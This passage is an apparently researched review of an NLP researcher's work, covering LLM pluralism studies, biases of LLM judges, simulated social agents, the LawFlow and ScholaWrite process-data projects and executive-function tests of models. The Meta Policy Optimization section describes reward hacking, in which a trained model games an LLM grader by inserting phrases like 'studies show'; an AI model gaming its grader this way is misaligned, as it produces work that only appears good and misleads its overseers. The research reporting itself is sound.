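*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared people's Goodreads reviews of 100 books with reviews by five models, including small versions of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. The study grouped sentences by topic, then grouped whole reviews by their mix of topics and called each of these groups a "perspective". When Gemini wrote as different invented people, its reviews touched on 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised but covered only 34% of the perspectives. Across all models and prompts, coverage of perspectives ranged from 28.5% to 51.6%,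 while a separate set of human reviews reached 97.6%. The models could raise nearly all the topics that people raise, but they combined them in far fewer ways. Sorting each book's reviews into just five perspectives is a coarse measure, however, and larger models might do better.

### Models as judges

Researchers also use LLMs instead of people to judge the quality of text. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such judgments are fair. The team had models answer 50 questions, then showed 16 models pairs of answers labeled with neutral names, such as "System Star" and "System Square", and asked which answer was better. They showed each pair in both orders, so a judge that chose the first-listed answer both times was choosing by position.

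Other tests looked for a preference for longer answers or for the judge's own. In two more, the team added a sentence to the prompt. One sentence claimed that 85% of people believed System Star was better, and the other mentioned that a system "likes to eat oranges and apples". The table shows how often selected judges displayed each bias:

| Judge | Goes by position | Prefers longer answer | Follows fake majority | Swayed by irrelevant detail | Prefers own answer |
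|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 17% | 56% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 63% | 86% | 6% | 58% |
| Vicuna, 13 billion parameters | 32% | 53% | 81% | 78% | 27% |
| People | 20% | 52% | 47% | 35% | – |

Koo and colleagues conclude that most LLMs are more biased than people and unsuitable as judges. That was fair for most of the models, but GPT-4 already resisted the fake majority and the irrelevant detail better than people did. Its main weakness was a preference for its own answers, though the test cannot easily show whether this was bias, because GPT-4's answers may have been better. The team replies that an automatic similarity score rated all the models' answers about equally good, but Kang's own thesis had shown that such scores miss a lot.

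The sixth test replaced the neutral names with the models' real ones, which should not affect a fair judge. GPT-4's preference for its own answers fell to 6%, but it chose whichever answer came first in both orders 46% of the time, up from 17%.

The models' rankings of the systems also matched people's rankings only moderately, at 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement among people was higher but still fairly low, at 0.54.

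These results come from models that are now several generations old, and Koo and colleagues warned that the results would date quickly. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) later tested 20 models for 30 biases and found every bias in at least some of the models. But the test used decision-making scenarios, so it does not show whether newer models judge text more fairly.

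### Simulated people who rarely disagree

Some social scientists hope to run experiments on simulated participants, each an LLM told to act as a particular kind of person. Earlier tests mostly checked whether such an "agent" answers surveys as the real person would. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent acts in line with its own answers. For instance, an agent that says it dislikes sweet drinks should turn down a soda. James Mooney, of Kang's department, and Josef Woldense, of Minnesota's Department of African American & African Studies, co-led the study.

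The team gave each agent an age, gender, region, education level and type of home area. Each agent rated its support for a statement from 1 to 5, on topics from taxes to whether Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi, and answered nine questions about how easily others change its mind. Pairs of agents then discussed the topic, and another LLM scored their final agreement from 1 to 5.

The agents seemed consistent at first, since pairs with similar views agreed more, as did pairs that had described themselves as open to persuasion. But pairs with the most opposed views still averaged about 3.6 for agreement, above the neutral midpoint of 3, and fewer than 1% of all conversations scored below 3. Mooney and colleagues assumed that opposed agents should disagree as strongly as like-minded agents agree. Like-minded pairs averaged about 4.2, or 1.2 above the midpoint, so by this estimate opposed pairs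 should have averaged about 1.8.

That assumption is debatable. People with opposite views often stay polite, and the study had no human conversations for comparison. Two other findings don't depend on it:

- Two agents that both strongly disliked something agreed less than two that both strongly liked it, by 0.62 points.
- Among pairs with opposite views, the team compared 28 combinations of openness with a pair of stubborn agents. Only six of them produced more agreement.

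These figures come from one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The team then ran six statistical tests on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. All seven passed the two tests of surface consistency, but none passed the tests for suppressed disagreement or for equal treatment of shared likes and dislikes. The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so the failures may not apply to the strongest current systems.

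Some objections to simulated participants would remain even with better models. The position paper *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* (2026) accepts that GPT-4 simulations predict the results of many human experiments well, but argues that a good prediction does not show how the model reached it. The model may have drawn on its training data or played the role in the prompt, without any of the social interaction that the researcher wants to study. On this view, simulations can suggest hypotheses and forecasts, but they are evidence about people only when researchers have stated and tested the assumptions behind them.

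Kang's group has used models as a source of diverse human views while also showing that they are poor substitutes for people. These positions are compatible because listing a view is much easier than behaving like someone who holds it. A person can read GPT-4's list of objections and discard the weak ones, but a researcher who replaces participants with agents has no human behaviour to check the agents against.

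The group used GPT-4 to count opinions and a model with 8 billion parameters to score most of the simulated conversations, although its own benchmark had shown LLM judges to be unreliable. In his 2026 research statement, Kang advises against treating LLM judges as neutral measuring instruments.

### The workshops

Kang helped to start a workshop series on pluralistic alignment. The first workshop was held at NeurIPS in 2024, and the conference's record, *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop*, lists nine organisers, including Kang, Wan and Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon. The second took place at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, in Seoul on 11 July 2026. ICML's *Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) also lists nine organisers, including Kang, Wan and Sap again, along with Taylor Sorensen. Kang writes in his research statement that he "founded" the workshop, but the conference records show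 that he organised it jointly with others.

The subject has also broadened since Kang's first paper on annotators. ICML's *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* describes a programme that draws on political philosophy and social science as well as machine learning, and explores how methods of governance and consensus-building could help handle conflicts between values.

### Objections

The most obvious objection is that a system representing everyone's values would also represent hateful ones. Overton pluralism avoids this by admitting only "reasonable" answers, but somebody must decide what is reasonable. The organisers of the Seoul workshop listed values that offend some cultural groups as a topic for papers, so they evidently regard the question as open. Hayati and colleagues acknowledged that their prompts could produce harmful opinions and advised researchers to review the topics first.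 Reviewing topics works for a research dataset, but not for a public chatbot, where the users choose them. Kang has acknowledged this problem but has done less to address it.

Kang has done more to address stereotyping. A system that predicts opinions from race or gender may treat everyone in a group as thinking alike. Wan and colleagues warned that models trained on demographic data could acquire new biases against some groups. They also found that demographics without the text predicted disagreement badly, which is another reason not to rely on such data. Kang's group has also tried starting from individuals, using collaborative filtering, the method behind many film recommendations, to predict a person's missing labels from the labels that they and others gave. The criteria in Hayati's study tie opinions to values rather than to types of people, but the agents in Mooney's study still began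 as demographic profiles.

It is also unclear who should count as a group. A distributionally pluralistic model must match some population, and its answers could differ greatly depending on whether that is a city, a country or the model's users. The seven ethnic categories in Wan's simulation follow American usage and would make little sense in a country such as India. Kang writes in his research statement that diversity exists at the level of individuals, groups and communities and changes over time. He describes work on individual preferences, group opinions and the values of whole societies. The work on societies is the least developed. He says it resolves conflicts between values, but the title of the paper he cites, *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), suggests a study of writing style. His plans include measures of diversity and test data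 from several cultures. Once someone has chosen a population, these could show how well a system represents it.

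## Recording how experts work: AI as a thinking partner, 2024–2026

A finished contract or scientific paper shows what its author decided but little of how they decided it, such as whether they abandoned a plan halfway or went back to a client with another question. Kang's earlier revision studies recovered some of this by comparing saved versions of a text. His current programme relies on process data, which are records of how a person did a task, such as keystrokes or steps taken.

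In his 2026 research statement, Kang argues that LLMs still struggle with long tasks that require planning, checking and revising. He wants to train models on records of people doing such work so that the models plan, revise and reason more like people do, a goal he calls "cognitive alignment."

His group records reading as well as writing. In one project, it tracked people's eye movements as they chose the better of two chatbot responses. Rereading the prompt suggests uncertainty, and going back and forth between the responses suggests indecision. Skipping many words can mean either carelessness or an easy choice. This is a general problem with process data, because the same behaviour can have opposite causes.

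The programme also assumes that the way people work is worth copying, or at least accommodating. Kang's studies have tested this less thoroughly than they have tested whether people and models work differently.

### LawFlow: setting up a small business

In *LawFlow*, Das, Le and colleagues (2025) compared how law students and AI models advise someone starting a business. Debarati Das of Kang's department led the study, and law professors Daniel Schwarcz and Brett McDonnell were among its authors. It appeared at COLM, a conference on language modelling.

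The lawyer had to recommend a legal form for the business and draft its governing document, usually an operating agreement that sets out who owns and runs the company. In one scenario, two doctors and an administrator want to leave their clinic and open their own. The administrator expects an equal share but has less money to contribute, and the doctors expect to run everything. The lawyer has to discover this disagreement in conversation, and it affects ownership, voting and perhaps whether one lawyer can represent all three.

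The team interviewed senior law faculty and students to draw up a five-stage plan of the work: gathering information, deciding on a recommendation, writing a memo to the client, drafting the agreement and, where necessary, considering tax. Law students then played the lawyers, and computer science students played the clients. The law students tagged each action with a step from the plan, and a web tool logged their notes and keystrokes. The sessions lasted 101 minutes on average. The team ran 20 scenarios, based on anonymised cases from a legal clinic, and analysed the last ten.

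For comparison, the team used OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, two "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The model received the scenario, the plan and a record of the steps so far. It wrote out the current step, as a dialogue or a description of the lawyer's actions, and then named the next one. The table shows how students and models followed the same plan:

| Measure | Law students | Models |
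|---|---|---|
| Share of planned steps carried out | 53% | 77% |
| Average visits to each step | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Loops back to earlier steps | 13.4 | 0.4 |
| Moves between stages | 12.8 | 5.3 |

The students skipped steps and returned to others, while the models mostly worked straight through. But the students' behavior varied greatly between sessions. The standard deviation of their loop count was 16.2, larger than the average, so a few sessions probably account for many of the loops.

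Of the two models, o1 went through the first four stages in order in every scenario, but R1 did so in only 40%. o1 also covered 85% of the tax steps, compared with 39% for the students and 19% for R1. Most of the scenarios involved little tax, so skipping those steps was probably sensible.

Das and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may have caused some of the models' linear behaviour. The prompt asked for the next step "from the plan", which doesn't encourage a model to go back. A student could learn something from the client an hour into the session and have to rethink the recommendation, but a model that also wrote the client's lines was unlikely to introduce such a surprise. The results are therefore weak evidence of how these models would behave with a real client.

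The study has little evidence on whether working straight through produces worse documents, and some of that evidence favours the models. A law professor assessed two cases and preferred the model's agreement in one. It was clearer and more complete than the student's, and it provided for the owners' children, whom the student had overlooked.

An LLM also reviewed the students' agreements, with mixed results. It flagged a clause that gave members the first right to buy a departing member's share but did not explain how to value the share, and the professor agreed that this was a real problem. It also flagged a rule requiring unanimous decisions, which the professor thought was much less of a problem in a company with two members, and it listed "capital contribution" as undefined when the agreement defined it.

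A student who keeps going back may be responding well to new information or may have missed something the first time. Kang writes that the people in the study sometimes repeated inefficient steps. The model o1 chose the same type of business entity as the students in 70% of cases, and R1 did so in 60%, but Das and colleagues do not establish who was right when they differed.

The sample limits the conclusions further. The paper doesn't state how many law students took part, and the cases were deliberately simple. Kang's research statement calls the participants "human lawyers", but they were students, whose habits may differ from those of a lawyer with 20 years in practice. Ten role-plays are enough to show that there are several reasonable ways to do the same task, but not to describe how lawyers work.

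The same problem affects a "workflow monitor" that the team built to flag unusual steps. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on eight of the students' sessions, and it rated 68% of the LLMs' steps as typical and 17% as far from normal. A monitor trained on so few sessions could easily flag a good idea that none of those students had.

The proposals for an assistant seem more useful than the monitor. The lawyer would sketch three to six main goals, and the AI would expand each into a checklist for the lawyer to prune. It would suggest questions during the first client meeting and later comment on the draft, rewriting it only if asked. This fits what the law students said they wanted, which was help finding gaps early on and a reviewer at the drafting stage. Kang's group is still developing these interfaces. According to Minnesota NLP's *LawFlow website*, the group also plans to collect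 more data and build tests of long legal tasks.

### ScholaWrite: months of keystrokes

Kang told the University of Minnesota in 2026 that his most rewarding projects follow professionals for two weeks to six months. That description fits *ScholaWrite* better than LawFlow, whose sessions averaged less than two hours. *ScholaWrite* recorded ten students' keystrokes over months as they wrote five scientific papers, and its dataset contains 61,504 edits. Grammarly supported the work, and Kang's group collaborated with the university's educational psychologists. The team released a preprint in February 2025, and the paper appeared in the main proceedings of ACL in July 2026, with Khanh Chi Le as first author.

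The team labelled the edits by intention to show when a writer was planning, producing text or revising it. People move among these activities throughout a project, but a model that writes a paper in one pass does not. The team wanted to know whether the keystroke data could help models work more like people in this respect.

They fine-tuned a Llama model, one of Meta's open LLMs, on the recorded edits. Its writing process became more like the students', but human judges rated its text worse. Kang writes in his research statement that training on such data improves both alignment with human writing and the quality of the text, but the judges' ratings contradict the claim about quality.

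One likely explanation is that keystroke logs contain false starts as well as good decisions and don't mark which are which. A model can learn to imitate a student's pauses and revisions without learning why the revisions improved the text. If so, process data may need judgments of quality as well as labels of intention. The result may also depend on the model, since a stronger one might make better use of the same records.

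All 61,504 edits come from only five papers, so one writing team's habits could affect a large share of the data. The dataset is useful for studying how those papers developed, but it can't show how scientists in general write.

The group has already begun a successor. Le argues in *ScholaWrite2.0* that current AI research assistants can observe what a person is doing but don't understand the intention behind it, and describes a pilot study with three researchers. Kang plans to record scientists for a year, adding video of their screens and rooms, filmed through smart glasses, and notes from their meetings. The added material should explain many edits that keystrokes alone cannot, such as a paragraph deleted because of something a colleague said. Recording this much also creates privacy problems that LawFlow mostly avoided by using role-play, and the people willing to be filmed at work for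 a year may not be typical.

### Psychologists' tests for models

Kang's group has also looked for differences between people and models in much simpler tasks. Karin de Langis led *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study that gave LLMs tests psychologists use to study executive functions, the mental abilities that let people hold information in mind, ignore distractions and change strategy. The paper appeared at EACL, the European computational linguistics conference.

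The team tested six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They varied the wording of the prompts, because small changes can affect a model's answers. The human figures come from earlier research:

| Task | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 50 digits | About 0% | 99–100% |
| Repeat 15 digits backwards | About 0% | 0–83% |
| Remember words while judging whether sentences make sense | 48% | 66–98% |
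| Say whether a symbol matches the one three turns earlier | 75% | 67–85% |
| Identify the middle letter despite conflicting neighbours | 93–96% | 40–60% |
| Sort cards by a hidden rule that changes | 77% | 12–32% |

The memory results are less impressive than they look. A person who hears 50 digits has to remember them, but a model can copy the list from its input, as de Langis and colleagues themselves point out. Reversing the list was much harder for the models, which suggests they had more trouble manipulating the information than storing it.

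The letter task, known as the flanker task, tests whether someone can ignore a distraction. The participant gives one answer if the middle letter is X or C and another if it is B or V. In "B B C B B", the outer letters point to the wrong answer. There are only two possible answers, so the models' 40–60% is about what guessing would produce.

In the card task, each card can be sorted by the colour, shape or number of its symbols. The participant must work out the current rule from feedback of "correct" or "incorrect", and the rule changes without warning after 10 to 15 cards. With the standard instructions, none of the six models did better than the score of about 33% expected from picking one of the three rules at random each time. When the team explained a strategy in the prompt, the best score rose to 52%.

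The models mostly failed to learn the first rule in the card task. As a result, they made few of the errors expected of an inflexible person, who learns one rule and keeps using it after it has changed. This suggests a more basic problem than the lack of cognitive flexibility that De Langis and colleagues infer from the results.

Reasoning helped with the letters. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 47% on the conflicting strings, and a version trained to reason scored 91%. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters improved from 64% to 98.5%. The reasoning models wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) to solve a problem that takes a person about half a second. Their method was very inefficient, but about as accurate as the human one.

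Reasoning helped much less with the cards. The Llama version did no better than before, and Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters reached 53% at best. Some chains of reasoning hit the 30,000-token limit before they finished. Here the difference from people clearly did make the models worse, because they failed at the task.

All these models were small or already dated when the paper appeared, so their scores are a poor guide to the best systems of December 2026. Some evidence suggests that the weakness was not limited to small models. Neuroscience News reported on a separate study that used the Stroop task, in which the test-taker names the colour of a word's letters and ignores what the word means. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% on very short lists to 15% on lists of 40 words, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also did very badly on the longer lists. Newer models have since replaced all three.

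It is also unclear what a low score means for a model. De Langis and colleagues note that card-sorting scores this low would suggest cognitive impairment in a person. But such scores matter in people because they correlate with other abilities, and the study found that this pattern does not hold in LLMs, which had large memory without good control. A test that predicts a patient's difficulties in daily life may predict very little about whether a model can help draft a contract. The results are stronger evidence against assuming that models have human-like minds than for the paper's suggestion that weak control is a core limit on their intelligence.

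### Meta Policy Optimization

Kang's group has also tried to build the human habit of reconsidering one's own standards into how models learn. Developers often train a model by having another LLM grade its answers against written criteria. The model may then learn "reward hacking", or scoring well without doing the task well. If the criteria reward essays for citing evidence, for example, it might put "studies show" in every paragraph. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) introduced Meta Policy Optimization, in which a second model revises the grading criteria during training. In the essay example, it could require the evidence to be specific and relevant. Kang writes that this reduces reward hacking because the criteria can change as new failures appear. But the second model is also an LLM judging text, so it may miss the same tricks as the grader, especially given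 the biases Kang's group found in such judges.

### Replacement, scale and junior lawyers

Kang calls his aim "human-centered amplification", meaning that AI should anticipate where an expert will have trouble, help with that part and adapt to the expert's way of working. For example, while a scientist drafts a paper's related-work section, agents in the background could read the cited papers and point out a sentence that overstates their findings. In Kang's division of labour, people frame the questions, choose among hypotheses, interpret surprises and look after the ethics, while agents take on large volumes of well-defined work.

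This boundary may not last, because a detailed record of how a lawyer plans a case is as useful for building a replacement as for building an assistant, and companies that use such data may not share Kang's preference. The University of Minnesota reports that he wants to extend the work to chemistry and biology, "toward self-driving labs", and his research statement describes agents that improve their own reasoning over time. He still presents them as partners, but as they get better at planning and revising, it becomes less clear which parts of the work will need a person.

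Kang's doubts about scale extend to training data, where he thinks the right examples matter more than the amount. His research statement describes choosing about 1,000 records of AI agents at work from roughly 200,000, favouring those that explored several options or failed in informative ways. He reports that training on this selection can beat some standard methods that rely on scale, but he cites no paper for the result. The result would support selecting data carefully, which developers can also do when training larger models. LLMs overtook the systems in his thesis, which is a reason for some caution here.

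His warning about junior professionals is more persuasive. Kang cites practising lawyers who say that AI already improves junior lawyers' performance, but that checking its output is hard, especially for people with little experience. He fears that juniors will trust AI too much, take shortcuts in their reasoning or be sidelined. The readers who trusted ScholarPhi's incomplete list of definitions are a small example of this excessive trust.

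Kang wants tools that teach juniors to check an AI's work critically. This is hard because an assistant that finds every gap in a draft leaves juniors no practice in finding gaps themselves. LawFlow and ScholaWrite recorded how people work, but neither measured whether people learn more or less with AI help. The other dangers in his statement, such as biased LLM judges and greater polarisation among experts, also come from everyday use.

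### Position in December 2026

In March 2026 the University of Minnesota announced that Kang had won a 2026–2028 McKnight Land-Grant Professorship, a $50,000 award for promising assistant professors. The title doesn't change his rank, and Minnesota NLP's home page still listed him as an assistant professor in June 2026.

An Open Philanthropy grant for testing AI agents paid for most of LawFlow. Kang also holds an award from the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers access to computing power and other resources. He names Google and Thomson Reuters among his funders and collaborators. Thomson Reuters sells legal research services, so it has an interest in how lawyers work.

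Kang still has a connection with Naver, where he worked before Carnegie Mellon. As part of what he calls his "commitment to Naver", he works on advertising, including ways to measure nostalgia and scepticism in people's responses to advertisements. He also studies how AI search engines may change the advertising market. Of all his research, this work is the least connected to how experts think.

Several junior researchers have shaped the current programme. De Langis held a university doctoral fellowship while working on the executive-function tests. Zae Myung Kim, who had worked on the revision studies, was first author of the Meta Policy Optimization paper. Khanh Chi Le contributed to LawFlow, ScholaWrite and the executive-function study.

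The group is also gaining a second faculty member. In its March announcement, the university said Alexander Spangher would join its NLP faculty and lead Minnesota NLP with Kang.
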